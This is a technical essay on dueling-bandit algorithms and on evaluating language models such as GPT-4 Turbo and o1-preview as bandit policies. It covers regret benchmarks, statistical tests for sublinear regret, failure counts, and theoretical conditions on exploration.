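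Their algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), assumes only that such a winner exists. For every pair of arms, it computes an optimistic win rate, which is the share of duels that i has won against j plus √(α ln t/n), where t is the round, n is the number of duels between the two arms and α is a constant above one half. RUCB picks a champion at random from the arms whose optimistic win rate against every rival is at least one half. The opponent is the arm with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion, with the champion's rate against itself set to one half. RUCB therefore duels the champion against itself only when every rival's optimistic win rate against it is below one half. In tests with up to 4.5 million duels, its regret was five to ten times lower than that of the best earlier method. The 2013 proof gives a regret bound of order K² log T because it adds a log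 T term for every pair of arms. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, credit a later analysis of RUCB with a bound of order K log T.

Double Thompson Sampling, by Wu and Liu, keeps a Beta distribution for each pair's win probability. It draws one value for each pair, and its first arm is the one that beats the most others in the drawn matrix. It then draws fresh values for how well each arm does against that first arm, whose own value is one half, and takes the highest as its second arm. Because the second draw is independent, the same arm can come up twice, and this happens more often as the distributions narrow around the true probabilities. Sampling alone could keep choosing the wrong first arm for a long time. Suppose the best arm beats every rival with probability 0.501, while the runner-up beats all the remaining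 arms with certainty. The runner-up will then often win the most pairs in the drawn matrix. Wu and Liu therefore use RUCB's optimistic win rates to exclude arms that are unlikely to be the winner, and a matching pessimistic rate to exclude opponents that clearly beat the first arm. The regret is of order K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner.

### When no arm beats all the others

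Preferences can form a cycle. Suppose X beats Y with probability 0.9, Y beats Z with probability 0.6, and Z beats X with probability 0.6. Every arm loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, and regret is undefined until we choose another benchmark. Three common benchmarks give three different answers for these arms.

The Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the other arms. X averages 0.65, Z 0.5 and Y 0.35, so X is the Borda winner, although Z would beat X in most duels. Zoghi and colleagues note that finding the Borda winner needs no new theory. It is an ordinary bandit problem, because dueling an arm with a random opponent gives a reward of 0 or 1 whose mean is the arm's average win rate.

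A Copeland winner is an arm that beats the most other arms, by any margin. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) uses this criterion because at least one such arm always exists, and proves regret bounds of order K log T without restrictive assumptions. The criterion doesn't choose among X, Y and Z, because each beats exactly one other arm.

The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over the arms such that an arm drawn from it beats any given arm at least half the time. One always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. For these three arms, it gives Z probability 2/3 and X and Y probability 1/6 each.

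The choice of benchmark also matters when a Condorcet winner exists. In Wu and Liu's five-arm example, the Condorcet winner has an average win rate of 0.501, while the runner-up has 0.875. Zoghi and colleagues argue for the Condorcet winner because users who compare the two arms directly will prefer it. That argument is good when those two arms are the alternatives. If an arm will face many different opponents, the runner-up is the better choice, and Wu and Liu concede that the Borda winner may be more appropriate in their example.

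### GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview in duels

In *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024, revised 2025), Xia, Liu and colleagues used language models in place of these algorithms. They tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, along with Llama 3.1 8B and three older OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. All five date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how models of late 2026 would perform.

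The prompt gave the model the role of a dueling bandit algorithm with five arms, one of which beat each of the others more than half the time. It defined the reward as the sum of the two chosen arms' probabilities of beating the best arm, and stated that dueling the best arm with itself gave the highest reward. In each round the model received the wins and win rates for all ten pairs and reasoned step by step before naming two arms. Runs lasted 2,000 rounds, although the printed prompt gives a horizon of 1,000. Each language model had 5 replicates, and each of nine algorithms had 20.

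Arms A to E make up the harder of the two main problems. In the easier one, the arms have utilities of 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best arm beats the second best in 71% of comparisons.

GPT-4 Turbo had lower weak regret than all nine algorithms on both problems. It quickly narrowed its choices to a few arms that usually included the best one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed, and on the harder problem they could get stuck comparing wrong arms with each other.

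Several features of the experiment make GPT-4 Turbo's win less impressive. The nine algorithms are meant to achieve low strong regret, and Winner Stays, which Chen and Frazier designed for weak regret, was not among them. Xia and colleagues shuffled the arms only once, so the best arm was number 5 in every five-arm problem they describe, and favouring the last arm on the list would have helped the model. With five replicates, the experiment also had about a one-in-three chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run out of five.

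Xia and colleagues contrast the result with the failures that Krishnamurthy and colleagues found with numeric rewards. But Xia's prompt combined a summarised history with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4 had avoided those failures when given the same combination. The difference may therefore come more from the prompt, and from weak regret being a lenient measure, than from the switch from rewards to duels.

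GPT-4 Turbo had higher strong regret than the best algorithms because it rarely settled on one arm. In one printed answer, it concluded that arm 5 was probably the best and then dueled it with arm 3 again to confirm its dominance. The regret from such repeated testing depends on the problem. On the harder problem, an agent that dueled the two best arms throughout would have a strong regret of 111, and Interleaved Filter wouldn't have settled by round 2,000 either. On the easier problem, the same agent would have a strong regret of about 429, while Interleaved Filter could stop testing after about 550 duels if it happened to start with the best arm. Xia and colleagues report that Interleaved Filter did settle on the best arm within the 2,000 rounds on the easier problem, while GPT-4 Turbo's regret kept rising.

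The o1-preview model dueled the best arm with itself more often than GPT-4 Turbo and had lower strong regret, but its weak regret was higher because it often chose two arms other than the best one. In one printed answer, o1-preview correctly named arm 5, which had won most of its duels against every other arm, as the likely winner. It then looked for the two arms with the best records against arm 5 and chose arms 3 and 2, which had beaten it 34% and 25% of the time. Under the prompt's rule, the reward for that pair is about 0.59, compared with 0.84 for arms 5 and 3 and 1 for arm 5 against itself.

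When Xia and colleagues asked whether an arm could duel itself, GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview answered, in the responses the paper prints, that it could not or that it would make no sense. One response added that the arm would win 100% of the time. In other printed responses, though, both models chose arm 5 for both sides of a duel, so they did not always avoid such pairs. Xia and colleagues attribute the tendency to a lack of similar tasks in the training data, which is possible but untested. The prompt may also have contributed, because its summary listed only pairs of different arms and never gave the probability of one half for an arm against itself. Adding both to the prompt would have shown whether the models misunderstood the problem or only lacked this information.

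GPT-4 Turbo narrowed its choices quickly, and it was also easy to mislead. When Xia and colleagues inserted a false history in which the best arm had lost ten duels out of ten to each rival, the model kept dueling wrong arms. Ten straight losses are strong evidence, so an agent would be right to avoid that arm for a while. But RUCB, with the α of 0.51 that Xia and colleagues used, would make the arm a possible champion again by about round 135, when the bonus for a pair with only ten duels passes one half. GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour showed no equivalent of that growing bonus. Xia and colleagues' remedy, LEAD, combines the model with Interleaved Filter.

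Performance also fell on two more complicated problems. The best arm beat every rival with probability 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, while the other four arms beat each other in a cycle. GPT-4 Turbo, the only language model tested on them, still had lower weak regret than the algorithms in the early rounds but lost that advantage later. In the 0.6 problem, arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.8, a higher win rate than the best arm has against any rival, so a model that relied on the highest win rates in the summary would favour the wrong arm.

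Xia and colleagues saw the same early lead and later decline when they raised the number of arms from five to ten. The summary then had to cover 45 pairs instead of 10. If they kept the same formula for the utilities, the gap of the second-best arm also shrank, from 0.214 to 0.190, so the ten-arm problem was slightly harder for any policy.

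## What can a finite regret curve show about long-run growth?

In the harder dueling problems of Xia and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's early lead did not last. Most bandit experiments with language models stop after 10 to 500 rounds, before such a reversal could appear, whereas logarithmic regret is a property of very long runs. A curve of a few hundred rounds can show that a policy is already failing, but not that its regret will keep growing slowly. For example, a policy that follows Thompson sampling for 500 rounds and then presses green forever has the same curve as Thompson sampling up to round 500. Even ordinary good and bad policies often have similar curves over a few hundred rounds.

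### The bounds at realistic run lengths

No policy can incur more than 0.2 regret per round on the five arms. The table compares this maximum and the regret of uniform play with the Lai-Robbins expression and the UCB1 bound.

| Rounds | Largest possible regret | Uniform play | 9.9 ln T (Lai-Robbins) | UCB1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 45 | 740 |
| 277 | 55 | 44 | 55 | 903 |
| 500 | 100 | 80 | 61 | 998 |
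| 2,000 | 400 | 320 | 75 | 1,220 |
| 7,100 | 1,420 | 1,136 | 87 | 1,422 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 136 | 2,214 |

The Lai-Robbins expression drops below the ceiling near T = 277 and below uniform play near T = 364, long before the UCB1 bound does. A 100-round experiment therefore can't confirm or contradict either result.

Regret can also be below the Lai-Robbins value at these lengths. In the 500-round runs by Gurjar and colleagues, Thompson sampling had a regret of 25.7 and UCB 17.6, both far below the Lai-Robbins value of 61. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, show the same thing for Thompson sampling on six arms with means between 0.005 and 0.05, where regret reaches the Lai-Robbins curve only at extremely large T. They also prove a version of the bound that holds at finite T, which subtracts a term of order ln ln T. Although this term grows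 slowly, it keeps their explicit formula below zero on the five arms until T passes about 10¹⁴, even with the smallest constant the theorem allows. This is partly due to a choice made for convenience in the proof.

The shape of the curve is also hard to determine. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report median rewards for Thompson sampling that correspond to a regret of about 10.6 at 100 rounds, 16.4 at 200 and 25.7 at 500. Extrapolating from the 100-round value gives 17.4 and 26.4 under logarithmic growth at the Lai-Robbins rate of 6.8 per doubling, and 15.0 and 23.7 under √T growth. The measured values lie between the two predictions. Thompson sampling's regret is logarithmic by theorem, but nobody could have established that from these three points.

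### Why regret starts out almost linear

Garivier and colleagues divide a run into three phases. At first, the policy pulls all arms about equally often and regret grows almost linearly. In the second phase, a transition, the data begin to distinguish the arms. In the last phase, further pulls mostly confirm what earlier data showed, and regret is logarithmic only in this phase. They add that runs in applications may often not reach the last phase, especially with many arms.

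The first phase exists because a policy without prior knowledge has no reason to treat the arms differently until it has seen rewards that distinguish them. Garivier and colleagues prove a precise version of this for policies that treat identical arms alike and do no worse when the wrong arms get worse, which include UCB1 and Thompson sampling. The proof compares the five arms with a problem in which every arm has mean 0.4, where each arm gets a fifth of the pulls by symmetry. The two problems differ only in blue, and each pull of blue provides 0.081 units of evidence about which problem the policy faces. Blue's share of the pulls can't rise far above a fifth until enough of this evidence has accumulated.

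The theorem covers little of this run. It guarantees that at least 36% of the first seven pulls go to wrong arms, but it guarantees nothing from about round 15 on. Garivier and colleagues expect the near-even phase to last much longer, to the order of K/kl rounds, where K is the number of arms and kl is the divergence between a wrong arm and the best one. For the five arms, that is 5/0.081, or about 62 rounds. After 62 rounds of even play, each arm has about twelve pulls, and the evidence against each wrong arm is still weak, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. In their simulations of two arms with means 0.5 and 0.49, the near-even phase appears to last beyond the first 625 rounds, which another of their theorems covers.

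So in a 100-round test on the five arms, the policy spends well over half the run in a phase where learning hardly reduces regret, which is why good algorithms reach a regret of 9 to 11, not so far from the 16 of uniform play. The problem is much worse with realistic click rates. If the best of six advertisements has a click rate of 5% and the runner-up 4%, K/kl is about 5,300 rounds. A 500-round experiment on those two would end before any policy could reliably tell them apart.

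### When a failing policy earns more

In the 2024 GPT-4 experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, total reward ranked the policies badly. They rescaled average reward so that always playing a wrong arm scores 0 and always playing the best arm scores 1. At T = 100, the median score was 0.55 for UCB and 0.47 for Thompson sampling. GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored 0.63, though it abandoned the best arm in half its runs. The same prompt at temperature 1 scored 0.70, the highest in the table, with a suffix failure rate of 0.40. The one configuration that avoided both kinds of failure scored 0.47.

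Chance explains part of this. Scores of 0.63 and 0.55 correspond to 52.6 and 51 wins in 100 rounds. Chance alone makes the wins in a single run vary by about 5, so the median of ten runs is uncertain by about 2 wins, more than the difference between the two policies. Scoring runs by the true means of the chosen arms instead of the rewards removes this noise.

The median also distorts the results, because failures barely affect it as long as fewer than half the runs fail. At T = 200, Greedy got stuck in 47% of its 1,000 runs but still had a median reward of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for Thompson sampling. GPT-4 with a raw history had a higher median than GPT-4 with a summary (0.65 vs. 0.54), even though it had more suffix failures.

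Even the exact expected regret would not separate the policies at T = 100. Suppose a policy tries each arm once and then stays on one arm, which is the right one in half the runs. Its regret is about 1 in those runs and about 20 in the others, so it averages about 10, the same as Thompson sampling. At T = 500 it averages about 50, about twice Thompson sampling's 25.7. On this problem, the regret from exploring and the regret from not exploring happen to be equal near T = 100.

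Park and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the five arms for 100 rounds. In one version, they reweighted the past losses shown to the model, dividing each by the probability with which the model had chosen that arm, which is a standard way to estimate the losses of all the arms. In the other version, they left the losses unchanged. Median rewards for the four combinations of model and version lay between 0.455 and 0.475. But the suffix failure rate was 0.2 for GPT-4o without reweighting and zero for the other three, and GPT-4 spread its choices across the arms much more evenly without reweighting (0.38) than with it (0.27).

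### Counting failures instead

Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted suffix failures instead, which works with few runs because the failure rates differ so much. If a policy's true suffix failure rate is 2%, like UCB's, two or more failures in ten runs occur only 1.6% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, they occur 99% of the time. Ten runs are therefore enough to distinguish GPT-4 with the basic prompt from UCB by suffix failures, though not by reward.

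A suffix failure isn't necessarily permanent, though. Under UCB1, the growing bonus eventually brings the policy back to a neglected arm, perhaps after the experiment is over. A high count of suffix failures at T = 100 is strong evidence of trouble mainly because good algorithms rarely have them on the same problem, so the comparison with baselines matters as much as the count.

Their second statistic, the evenness score, is the least-chosen arm's share of rounds times the number of arms. Good policies keep trying bad arms, but less and less often, so the score should fall as the run gets longer. Between T = 100 and T = 200, it fell from 0.18 to 0.12 for UCB, from 0.28 to 0.23 for Thompson sampling, and from 0.33 to 0.29 for GPT-4 with its successful prompt. GPT-4's least-chosen arm went from about 6.6 pulls to 11.6, while proportional growth would have given 13.2. Krishnamurthy and colleagues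 count this as success, and the suffix failures and run-by-run plots support them, but the two GPT-4 scores are also consistent with a policy that keeps spreading some of its pulls across all the arms indefinitely.

A policy can also pass both checks and still have linear regret. Suppose it soon drops red, yellow and purple, then alternates between blue and green forever. It never abandons the best arm, and its least-chosen arm has a tiny share, but it loses an average of 0.1 per round. GPT-4 Turbo behaved much like this in the dueling experiments.

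### Two tests for sublinear growth

Park and colleagues found no method in the literature for directly testing with finite data whether regret grows sublinearly, so they proposed two.

The trend test looks at whether regret per round, R(t)/t, is falling. One counts the number s of steps at which R(t)/t is larger than R(t+1)/(t+1). The null hypothesis is that there is no decreasing pattern, and the p-value is at most

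(1/2ᵀ⁻¹) · Σₖ C(T−1, k), with k running from s to T−1,

where C(T−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T−1. This is the probability of getting s or more heads in T−1 tosses of a fair coin.

The regression test fits a straight line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of t. If regret grows like a power of t, the slope of the line is that power. A slope of 1 means linear growth, 0.5 means growth like √t, and any slope below 1 counts as evidence of sublinear regret. The logarithm of a negative regret is undefined, so Park and colleagues use −10 in its place.

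The longest runs had 500 rounds and two arms. GPT-4o received each arm's total past loss, including losses from rounds when it hadn't chosen that arm. The comparison algorithms were follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), which favours the arm with the smaller total loss but smooths its choice with a penalty, and follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL), which adds random noise to the totals and picks the arm with the smaller result. Both have sublinear regret on every sequence of bounded losses.

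| Losses | GPT-4o slope | FTRL slope | FTPL slope | GPT-4o p-value, trend test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn uniformly from a range fixed for each arm | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Normally distributed around a fixed mean | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Drifting along a straight line | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Rising and falling like a sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's regret is sublinear here, though relatively worse than in their shorter runs with the raw history. To give the difference some scale, doubling the run multiplies regret by 1.8 at a slope of 0.85 and by 1.5 at a slope of 0.60. The evidence is also uneven. In the sine-wave case the trend test is not significant at the 5% level, and in the drifting case the regression has a p-value of 0.5. Above all, GPT-4o saw the losses of both arms in every round, so it never had to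 explore, and the results don't show whether it would fail to explore, which is the most important failure in a bandit problem.

The tests were more useful for identifying possible failures. In one experiment, the experimenters waited for GPT-4 to give its probabilities for each round, then assigned a loss of 10 to the arm it favoured and 0 to the other. The better fixed arm then loses at most 5 a round on average, so a model that keeps giving its favoured arm a probability of 0.7 has a regret of at least 2 a round. In another experiment, the low-loss arm alternated, with some noise added. Across 20 repetitions, neither test could reject linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo in either experiment. On a noiseless alternating sequence designed to make simple leader-following fail, GPT-4 recognised the pattern and had low regret.

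In those cases the tests were sound, but a pass means much less than a fail. Consider a policy on the five arms that tries each arm six times and then commits to the arm with the highest average. Six samples are few, and the binomial probabilities give it about a 48% chance of picking blue; call it half. The 30 trial rounds cost 4.8. After that the policy loses nothing in half the runs and 0.2 a round in the others, so its expected regret after round 30 is

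R(t) = 4.8 + 0.1(t − 30) = 1.8 + 0.1t.

This is a straight line, and the policy loses 0.1 a round forever. But R(t)/t = 0.1 + 1.8/t falls at every step after round 30, towards 0.1 instead of zero. Over 500 rounds that makes 470 decreases in 499 steps, and the trend test gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The regression also makes this linear regret look sublinear. Fitted to the expected regret over 500 rounds, it gives a slope of about 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.85 on uniform losses. GPT-4o may well have sublinear regret there, but a slope of 0.85 doesn't establish it.

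Any straight line with a positive intercept passes both tests, and almost every learner does worse at the start than later, which is enough to make the intercept positive. The p-value from the trend test also assumes independent steps, but successive values of R(t)/t share nearly all their data.

| Policy on the five arms | Regret at T = 500 | Suffix failures | Evenness | Trend test | Fitted slope |
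|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate through all arms throughout | 80 | 0 | 1 | not sublinear | 1.00 |
| Rotate for 30 rounds, then commit, rightly in half the runs | 52 | 0.5 | 0.06 | sublinear | 0.88 |
| Rotate for 30 rounds, then alternate between blue and green | 52 | 0 | 0.06 | sublinear | 0.88 |

All three policies have linear regret, and the last one passes every check. A better check is the regret added each time the run doubles. A logarithmic curve adds a constant amount, about 6.8 on this problem in the long run. The last two policies add 12.5 between rounds 125 and 250, and 25 between rounds 250 and 500. Plotting each run separately also reveals the committing policy, since half its runs are flat after round 30 and the other half climb steeply.

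### How many runs are enough?

If a policy never fails in n runs, the largest failure rate that would produce that result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 45% for 5 runs, as in Xia and colleagues' experiment, 26% for 10 runs, as for most of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' GPT-4 configurations, and 7% for 40 runs. A two-sided interval is a little wider, with a limit of 31% for 10 runs. For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

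The longer the run a claim covers, the lower the failure rate has to be. A policy that settles on a wrong arm with probability q loses 0.2q a round on average. Over 2,000 rounds, a failure rate of 19% adds as much regret as the Lai-Robbins value of 75. Over a million rounds, the Lai-Robbins value is 136, and a rate of 0.07% adds that much. Ruling out a rate of 0.07% by counting would take about 4,400 runs without a failure. Such failures are easy to miss in a short comparison. The UCB baseline without a logarithm in its bonus had the lowest regret of all policies in the 500-round comparison by Gurjar and colleagues, and it gets stuck in only 1% or 2% of runs. If those runs never recover, its average regret overtakes Thompson sampling's somewhere between 10,000 and 24,000 rounds.

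A prompt's record of no failures is weaker evidence of reliability when many prompts were tried. If ten configurations each had a true failure rate of 30%, there is about a 25% chance that at least one would get through ten runs without a failure. The remedy is to test the best configuration again in new runs, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did.

How to read the error bars on a regret curve also depends on what varies between replicates. In Park and colleagues' plots, the error bars show variation across the loss sequences they generated, not across repeated runs of the model on the same sequence. Both kinds of spread are informative, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge how reliable the model is.

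### Rare runs with enormous regret

In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms that attain the Lai-Robbins constant, such as Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a relative of UCB1 that builds its index from the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For normal and many other continuous reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x for x up to a fixed fraction of T. A typical run has logarithmic regret, but occasionally a run has regret proportional to T.

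These disasters almost always begin with bad luck on the best arm. A wrong arm can look best for most of a run only if it is lucky over a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in T. The best arm can look bad after only about log T unlucky pulls, and the algorithm then rarely tries it. The probability of those unlucky pulls shrinks exponentially in log T, so it falls only as a power of T.

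When rewards are 0 or 1, this can be worked out by hand. The theorem assumes that no two arms tie, so take a blue arm with mean 0.6 and a green arm with mean 0.4. If blue's first m pulls all give 0, KL-UCB's index for blue stays below 0.4 until ln t exceeds 0.511m, where 0.511 is kl(0, 0.4). For this to last about 1,000 rounds, m has to be about 14, and the probability of 14 zeros in a row is 0.4¹⁴, or about three in a million. In general, the probability of this lasting T rounds falls much faster than 1/T, like T^(−1.79), where 1.79 is ln 0.4/ln 0.6. But the exponent approaches 1 as the gap shrinks, and is 1.07 for means of 0.42 and 0.40. Fan and Glynn checked the formula in simulations with three smaller gaps and runs of up to 10,000 rounds.

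For normal rewards, the standard deviation of regret therefore grows at least nearly as fast as √T on every problem, not just on some, as in Lattimore and Szepesvári's exercise. Twenty runs will usually include none with very large regret, in which case the standard error computed from them will also be too small.

The tail gets heavier when the rewards differ from what the algorithm assumes. If KL-UCB expects normal rewards with variance 1 and the true variance is 2, expected regret grows about as fast as √T instead of log T. Streaks in the rewards also make the tail heavier. Fan and Glynn consider 0/1 rewards with a best mean of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. With independent rewards, the tail falls like x^(−1.34). If the best arm instead gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0, its long-run mean is still 0.8, but the tail falls only like x^(−0.58) and expected regret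 grows at least about as fast as T^0.42. Testing a policy on independent simulated clicks would not reveal these effects.

Multiplying KL-UCB's exploration term by 1 + b multiplies expected regret by about the same factor, but the probability of regret above x then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). So of two regret curves averaged over a few dozen runs, the higher one may belong to the policy that is less likely to incur very large regret.

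Fan and Glynn's theorems concern algorithms with a fixed rule, and nobody has derived the tail of a language model's regret. GPT-4's stuck runs were also runs in which it gave up on the best arm early, but they made up about half of its runs rather than three in a million, so ten replicates were enough to find them.

### What the queries cost

Krishnamurthy and colleagues made one query per round, for a total of about 200,000 on GPT-3.5 and 50,000 on GPT-4, which was slower and had unpredictable usage limits. Three hundred runs of 500 rounds would take 150,000 queries for a single prompt.

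With a raw history, the prompt also grows each round. The model reads a total of 4,950 lines of history in a 100-round run, about 125,000 in a 500-round run and about two million in a 2,000-round run. Park and colleagues note that their costs grew with the square of the horizon, so they switched from GPT-4 to the cheaper GPT-4o for runs of 100 and 200 rounds, and to a summarised history for runs of 500. These were sensible changes, but they mean that the short and long runs tested different policies, so the results across horizons don't form the regret curve of any single policy.

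An experimenter can test whether a model recovers from an unlucky start by writing one into the prompt and running the model from there. Blue gives 0 on its first three presses with probability 0.064, so 20 runs that begin with this history contain as many unlucky starts as about 310 ordinary runs. The history should look like one the model would have produced itself, because even UCB's next choice depends heavily on which policy generated the history it receives.

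### What a report of a model's regret should contain

- **The whole policy.** This includes the model version, the full prompt, the history format, the temperature, any limit on reasoning, and the treatment of malformed answers. If any of these changes with the horizon, the results belong in separate curves.
- **The problem.** The report should give the number of arms, their means and their names, and state whether the experimenter shuffled the best arm's position between runs.
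- **The definition of regret.** A reader needs to know whether the figures use true means or observed rewards, and whether the model saw the payoffs of arms it didn't choose.
- **Reference lines.** The largest possible regret and the regret of uniform play show how much room the problem leaves. K/kl shows roughly how many rounds pass before learning can pay.
- **Baselines on the same problem.** Greedy and Thompson sampling cost almost nothing to run a thousand times. For UCB, the report should state the bonus.
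- **Every run.** A plot of individual runs, or at least a histogram of how often each run chose the best arm, shows a split that a mean or a median can hide.
- **Failure counts with limits.** "No failures in 10 runs" should appear together with "so the true rate could be as high as 26%".
- **Regret added per doubling.** The last two or three doublings are more informative than a slope fitted to the whole curve.
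- **The search.** The report should state how many prompts and settings the experimenters tried, and whether the figures for the chosen one come from new runs.
- **The longest horizon the claim covers.** If the model will make a million choices and the test had 500 rounds, the report should give the reason for expecting the same behaviour in the remaining 999,500.

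## Does any theorem bound the regret of an unmodified language model?

The only theorems that bound the regret of an unmodified language model seem to be lower bounds. These bounds hold for every policy, and a language model with a fixed prompt is a policy. So for any model, there is a five-armed problem with rewards of 0 and 1 on which its regret over 2,000 rounds is at least 5. Nobody appears to have published a useful upper bound for an off-the-shelf model, meaning one below the worst possible regret. The closest theorems describe an idealised model or cover an algorithm that sometimes overrides the model.

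### What a regret bound covers

The UCB1 bound holds for every bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1, at every horizon. It is this general because UCB1's formula determines the algorithm's choice after every possible history, including histories that no run has produced.

A language model's weights also fix the probability of each choice, but nobody knows how to work out these probabilities without running the model. With the five buttons, a summarised history and 100 rounds, the model could receive about 43 trillion different records of wins and losses. Someone who ran it on all of them and noted the probability of each button could calculate its exact regret on every five-button problem and find the largest. That would be an upper bound, but only for one prompt at one horizon.

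Testing only a sample of the records takes much less computation, but a bound then requires assuming that the model behaves similarly on the untested ones. This assumption is hard to defend because renaming the arms can raise a model's regret from almost zero to more than that of random play. No one has also shown that a model meets the conditions that the UCB1 and Thompson sampling proofs require, such as exact counts. If the prompt states the number of rounds T, changing T changes the policy, so a claim about how regret grows with T would concern a different policy at each T.

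### Two conditions for sublinear regret

Even without a proof for a particular model, one can derive conditions that any policy must meet to have sublinear regret on every problem.

A policy that keeps a fixed minimum probability on every arm has regret that grows linearly, which is why epsilon-greedy has to lower ε over time. A model that always gives each of the four wrong buttons at least a 1% chance loses at least 4 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.008 a round. Over 2,000 rounds that is 16, which is hard to detect because a good algorithm loses more than that by exploring. The loss stays below the Lai-Robbins value of 9.9 ln T until about round 11,500, but by round 100,000 it is 800, against a Lai-Robbins value of 114. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button in the 2024 experiments, even its least-chosen button got about 8% of the presses, with no decline over 200 rounds. If that continued,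 GPT-4 would lose at least 0.066 a round.

Strictly speaking, a standard transformer that answers at a temperature above zero always breaks this condition. The network normalises its internal values before it scores the possible next words, so the scores stay within fixed limits and no word's probability can fall below a fixed minimum. If two scores can differ by at most 30 at temperature 1, the best button is at most e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times more likely than a wrong one. Regret is then linear in the limit, but the minimum probability adds less than 1 to it over the first ten trillion rounds. How much the minimum matters in practice therefore depends on its size. Temperature zero removes the minimum, as do sampling settings that cut off unlikely words.

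The other condition is that the policy must never permanently stop trying an arm. If a win and a loss are both possible on every arm, every finite record of wins and losses has some chance of occurring. So if the policy never tries blue again after some reachable record, its regret is linear on every such problem where blue is best. Suppose a policy tries each button three times and permanently drops any button that fails all three. Blue fails all three with probability 0.064, so the policy's expected regret grows by about 0.013 a round, reaching 26 over 2,000 rounds and 1,280 over 100,000. If the policy waits for ten failures instead of three, its expected regret is only about 2 over 100,000 rounds, but it still grows in proportion to T.

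*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) uses a lemma by Daniel Russo about how much an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule must explore to identify the best arm. If the probability of trying an arm, summed over all rounds, is infinite for every arm, the agent becomes certain which arm is best, but if the sum is finite for some arm, the agent never entirely rules out that this arm is best.

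A probability of 1/t in round t satisfies both conditions, because it falls to zero while its sum keeps growing, reaching about 12 by round 100,000. A probability of 1/t² falls too fast, because its sum over all rounds never exceeds 1.65. A policy can meet both conditions and still have linear regret. For example, a policy that tries each arm with probability 1/t and otherwise always presses green has linear regret when blue is best. Both conditions concern every future round, so no finite run can confirm that a model meets them.

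### How close to Thompson sampling is close enough?

A model might inherit a regret guarantee by imitating an algorithm that has one. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of arms. If one policy presses blue and green with probability 0.50 each, and another presses them with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is 0.01. If a model's choice probabilities are within distance d of Thompson sampling's after every history, its extra regret on the five arms is limited as follows.

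1. Run both policies side by side, with the same random numbers as far as possible. While their histories agree, they choose different arms in a given round with probability at most d.
2. The probability that their histories have diverged by round t is therefore at most d × t.
3. After that, the model can lose up to 0.2 a round more than Thompson sampling. Its expected extra loss in round t is at most 0.2 × d × t.
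4. Summed over T rounds, the extra regret is at most about 0.2 × d × T²/2.

A distance of 0.01 keeps this below 10 at T = 100, but the distance has to be 0.000025 at T = 2,000 and 0.00000001 at T = 100,000. Even 0.000025 would be hard to check. If Thompson sampling presses blue half the time after some history, estimating the model's probability to within 0.000025 takes about 400 million answers to that one prompt. An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities directly does not need those answers, but still has to check every history.

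The bound is pessimistic because Thompson sampling usually recovers from a stray press. If each stray press added only its own loss of 0.2 to the regret, a distance of 0.01 would add 4 over 2,000 rounds and 200 over 100,000. The added regret would still be linear in T, and errors that reinforce each other can do more damage.

Phan and colleagues study a two-armed bandit policy that samples from an approximation to the correct distribution, as is common when the exact one is too hard to compute. They measure the error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. For any error limit, however small, they construct approximations that stay within it in every round and still give the policy linear regret.

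As a simplified example, suppose exact Thompson sampling has become certain that arm 1 is best, while the approximation keeps giving arm 2 a 1% chance, which is the permanent floor from the first condition. The divergence of the approximation from the exact distribution stays at ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Now suppose exact Thompson sampling gives arm 1 a 1% chance and the approximation gives it none. The divergence in the other direction is again about 0.01. If arm 1 is best, the approximation never collects the data to show it, whereas the exact policy would try arm 1 about once in a hundred rounds and learn from the result. The proof of this second case assumes a prior under which the rewards of arm 2 reveal nothing about which arm is better.

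The same thing can happen on the five arms with a uniform prior. Suppose a model follows Thompson sampling but rounds any probability below 1% down to zero. If blue pays nothing on its first nine presses, which happens in about one run in 3,800, Thompson sampling will never give it more than about a 0.6% chance until it presses blue again, so the rounded version never presses it again. This adds only about 52 to the expected regret over a million rounds, but the added regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. A model that writes its probabilities to two decimal places rounds in much the same way.

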